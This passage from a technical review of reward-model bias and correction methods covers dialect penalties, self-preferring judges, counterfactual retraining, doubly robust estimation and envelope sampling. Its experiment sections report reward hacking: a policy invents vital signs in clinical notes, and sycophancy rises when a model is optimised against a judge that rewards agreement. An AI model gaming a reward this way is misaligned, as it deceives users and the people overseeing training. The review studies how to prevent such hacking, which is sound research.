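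*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found no consistent penalty for AAL. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in mainstream English or AAL. Averaged over the models, the mainstream version scored higher for algorithm problems, but the AAL version scored higher for logic and planning. The differences were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations.

This test changes only the prompt, so the score differences it finds may not affect which answers the reward model prefers. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. A difference between prompts would still affect any scorer that applies one cut-off to all prompts.

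Yang's measurements of ordinary language models matter for scorers that use the policy's own probabilities or gradients. Nine base models had an average loss 0.56 higher per token on AAL text than on mainstream text. At that rate, a 50-token answer in AAL would be about a trillion times less probable than its mainstream equivalent. RAPPO, which compares the probabilities that the reference policy gives to whole answers, would then class nearly every pair in which an AAL answer was preferred to a mainstream one as unaligned, making it a candidate for removal. Yang measured the loss on problems, not answers, so the size of this effect is a guess.

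The gradients also differed, with an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions) of 0.35 between the mainstream and AAL versions of the same problem, compared with 0.57 between two unrelated problems in mainstream English. GRIFT, which sorts answers into two groups by their gradients, might therefore group answers by dialect instead of separating honest answers from hacks. Yang trained no models, so these results do not show how such a filter would affect a policy.

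### Values from pretraining and judges that favour their own writing

A scorer can also have biases that its preference labels did not cause, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) claim in the title of their paper, *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining*. Yang uses their method, in which reward models score single words as replies to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the mainstream ones, although the same models sometimes penalised the dialect in full problems. A test on single words therefore cannot predict how a reward model will score whole answers.

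The starting model also mattered in Yang's tests. Among reward models from the research institute Ai2, one built on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured mainstream English by 0.41 points on average, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAL by 0.19. If a scorer's starting model can affect its preferences this much, cleaning the preference labels may not be enough to remove a bias.

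Judges may also favour text they wrote, as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) claims. If a dataset combines answers from several models and the judge is one of them, its answers would then get higher weights than equally good answers from the others. A developer could test for this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers that humans rated equally good. Using a judge from a different model family would prevent direct self-preference, but the judge might still share habits with the models it scores if they were trained on similar text.

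### Independent labels and checks by group

The simplest protection is to train the scorer on labels from people who did not label the policy's data. Suppose each group of raters mislabels 20% of the pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both groups will be wrong on 4% of pairs, so the second group will contradict four-fifths of the first group's mistakes. If both groups make the same mistakes because they both prefer flattery, the second group will contradict none of them. High agreement between the groups can mean that both are accurate or that both have the same bias.

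A check by group compares the scorer's errors on different kinds of samples, such as dialects, topics or authors. It needs reliable labels in each group, and many of them if the differences are small. With two unrelated sets of comparisons, it would take about 1,800 in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 78% to 74%. The method of Mire and colleagues needs fewer comparisons because each one appears in both dialects, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. A developer could test a scorer that supplies weights in the same way, by rewriting samples in another dialect or style and measuring how much the weights change.

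If the check finds a gap, the developer can rescale the weights. In the two-group example, multiplying the smaller group's weights by 2.45 restores its share to 10%. This is right only if the two groups' samples are equally good. If the smaller group's samples contain more errors, rescaling gives those errors more weight in training. Rescaling also leaves the order within the group unchanged, so it would not help the classifier in the table above tell the smaller group's good samples from its bad ones. A developer can only check groups that someone has thought of and can identify in the data.

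### Counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases they had found in the reward models by training them further on new examples. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer remained the winner, so the new pair linked the feature to rejection. They also added some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data varied.

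The average rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The conflict rate fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

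The training data suggest that it is easy to overcorrect. Among 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains jargon, the winner has it in 544 and the loser in 456. Adding 88 pairs in which only the loser has jargon would balance the counts, but adding many more would train the model against jargon even where it is appropriate. Balancing the counts for lists would take 310 added pairs. A developer should therefore measure each bias before deciding how many examples to add.

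The new pairs also target the feature less precisely than the ties Moya and colleagues used, because the rewritten answer had lost the original comparison and is usually worse in other ways. The reward model can therefore fit the label from quality alone and learn little about the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use their corrected reward models to train a policy or weight data, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

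### Reviewing the samples that lost weight

People could also inspect a random selection of the samples that the scorer has downweighted and judge whether they deserved it. If they inspect 100 and find that 30 were good, the estimate of 30% has a sampling error of about 5 points. If a smaller group supplies a tenth of the downweighted samples, only about 10 of the 100 will come from it, and the error for that group will be about 14 points. Drawing 100 samples from each group would avoid this.

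Reviewing only the downweighted samples can miss unequal treatment. The table shows a scorer that flags samples from two groups. In each group, 60% of the samples are good.

| Group | Good samples | Bad samples | Good samples flagged | Bad samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 540 | 360 | 30 | 70 |
| Smaller | 60 | 40 | 15 | 35 |

In both groups, 30% of the flagged samples are good, so the reviewers would see no difference. But the scorer has flagged 5.6% of the good samples in the larger group and 25% of those in the smaller one. The reviewers would also have to inspect unflagged samples to discover this.

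The reviewers should not see the scores, since they might defer to them. They should also come from more than one background, because people who share the scorer's bias will approve its decisions. A single verdict per sample would conceal real differences in values among the reviewers, just as it would among the original annotators.

### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach combines two models of the data, either of which may be wrong, so that their errors partly cancel. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to preference learning. (This is a different group from Xu, Ye and Ruan, who studied importance weighting.) The method estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference policy that generated the training data.

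One way to estimate this is to train a preference model and use its predictions, which fails if the model is wrong. Another is to reweight the recorded comparisons by how much more probable each answer is under the new policy, which fails if the developer has the wrong probabilities for the reference policy. The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and uses the reweighted data to correct them. For a comparison between answers y₁ and y₂, it is

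½[ĝ(π, y₁) + ĝ(π, y₂)] + ½[ρ(y₁) − ρ(y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

Here ĝ(y₁, y₂) is the predicted probability that y₁ beats y₂, ĝ(π, y) is the average prediction for the new policy's answers against y, and ρ(y) is the probability of y under the new policy divided by its estimated probability under the reference policy. Z is 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. The last bracket is the preference model's error on the recorded comparison.

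Suppose the reference policy gives an honest answer half the time and a flattering one otherwise, and the new policy is always honest. If people prefer the honest answer 70% of the time, and a tie between two honest answers counts as half a win, the new policy should win 60% of comparisons with the reference policy (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). The table shows what the method estimates, given enough data, when the preference model wrongly predicts 40%, and when the developer wrongly believes the reference policy was honest 80% of the time.

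| Preference model | Reference probabilities | Predictions alone | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The estimate is exact if either model is right. If both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, so two small errors have little effect. Xu and colleagues prove that the same product appears in the bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one available.

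Xu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a test with film reviews, where a classifier supplied the preferences and they knew the right answer. When both models were wrong, the error stayed high and hardly improved beyond 800 samples. When either model was right, the error was much smaller, and when both were right, it was close to zero at 1,500 samples. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred the method's policy to those trained with cDPO, Robust DPO and Dr. DPO in 63.5%, 65.0% and 72.5% of comparisons, respectively. After training on Anthropic's dialogue data, the method did about as well as those three on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Xu and colleagues suggest that it did no better there because the other three methods allow for wrong labels, while the preference model used in their own method did not.

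The guarantee also requires the reference policy to give reasonable probability to everything the new policy might write. If an answer is common under the new policy but very rare in the data, the ratio ρ is very large and the estimate depends on a few comparisons. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the ratio, which makes training more stable but weakens the correction.

The method has a more serious limit for a biased scorer, because it treats the recorded human choices as correct. Suppose the intended values favour the honest answer 70% of the time, but the raters chose it only 40% of the time. A preference model that had learned the intended values would predict a win rate of 60%. The correction would treat the gap between that prediction and the raters' choices as model error and lower the estimate to 45%. Doubly robust estimation can therefore protect against errors in the models but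 not against bias in the labels. The statistical framework for biased AI feedback mentioned at the start has a similar limit, since it also relies on correct human labels.

### Choosing which outputs to relabel

A developer who can afford only a few expert labels to correct a judge must choose which outputs to label. A random sample of what the model currently writes may contain none of the outputs that the judge gets wrong. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which looks for outputs that could become common once training has optimised the model against the judge.

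A judge can look accurate on average and still be dangerous to optimise against. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and the judge scores them 1 when the correct score is −1. It correctly scores all the good outputs 0, so its average error is only 0.02. But optimisation multiplies the odds of each output by e^(κr), where r is its score and κ is the strength of the optimisation (1/β in the notation used earlier). At κ = 5, the share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 60%. An expert who labelled 100 outputs from the original model would have had a 37% chance of finding no bad ones.

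Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the value lost by training on a corrected judge is at most

(κ/2) · C · V

where V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the distribution that supplied the labelled outputs. C is the largest factor by which an output could be more common in a trained model than in that distribution. C is large if training could make some outputs common that were rare in the labelled sample.

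The method works in four steps:

1. Train a model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Consider every reward function within a set distance of the judge, and find the highest probability that training on any of them could give to each output. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one gives the envelope, the distribution with the smallest possible worst-case C.
3. Sample outputs from the envelope by generating them with the model from step 1 and accepting the less probable ones more often.
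4. Have experts label these outputs, correct the judge, and train the original model against it.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger one judged how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so a model could raise its score by inventing them. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the labels that physicians would normally supply, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after reading eight labelled notes. The table compares the results after 128 training updates.

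| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained on a judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained on a judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

With the same number of labels, envelope sampling prevented the hacking that followed the ordinary correction. But quality was only 0.007 higher than before training, so the main benefit was avoiding damage. The model that labelled the notes also produced the quality scores, so its mistakes could affect both the correction and the test.

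In the other experiment, on flattery, a larger Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. Dandapanthula and colleagues instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after optimisation against the judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope answers reduced it to 2.1%.

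The second result is cleaner than a real application would be. The experiment allowed only 116 answers, two to each of 58 questions, so fewer than 256 labels would cover them all. The correction also replaced the judge's score with the true one for each labelled answer, whereas a real judge would have to generalise from the labels to new answers.

The theory assumes the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify this. If the judge is wrong by more than this distance, the envelope may miss the outputs that matter. The method also requires an extra training run against a judge the developer already distrusts.

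Envelope sampling corrects a reward before optimisation, and Dandapanthula and colleagues did not use it to set weights for a fixed dataset. It is most useful for finding bad outputs that a judge overrates. It is less useful for finding good samples that a scorer has wrongly downweighted, because a model trained to maximise that scorer's reward is unlikely to produce many of them. Someone would still need to review the samples with low weights to find these errors.
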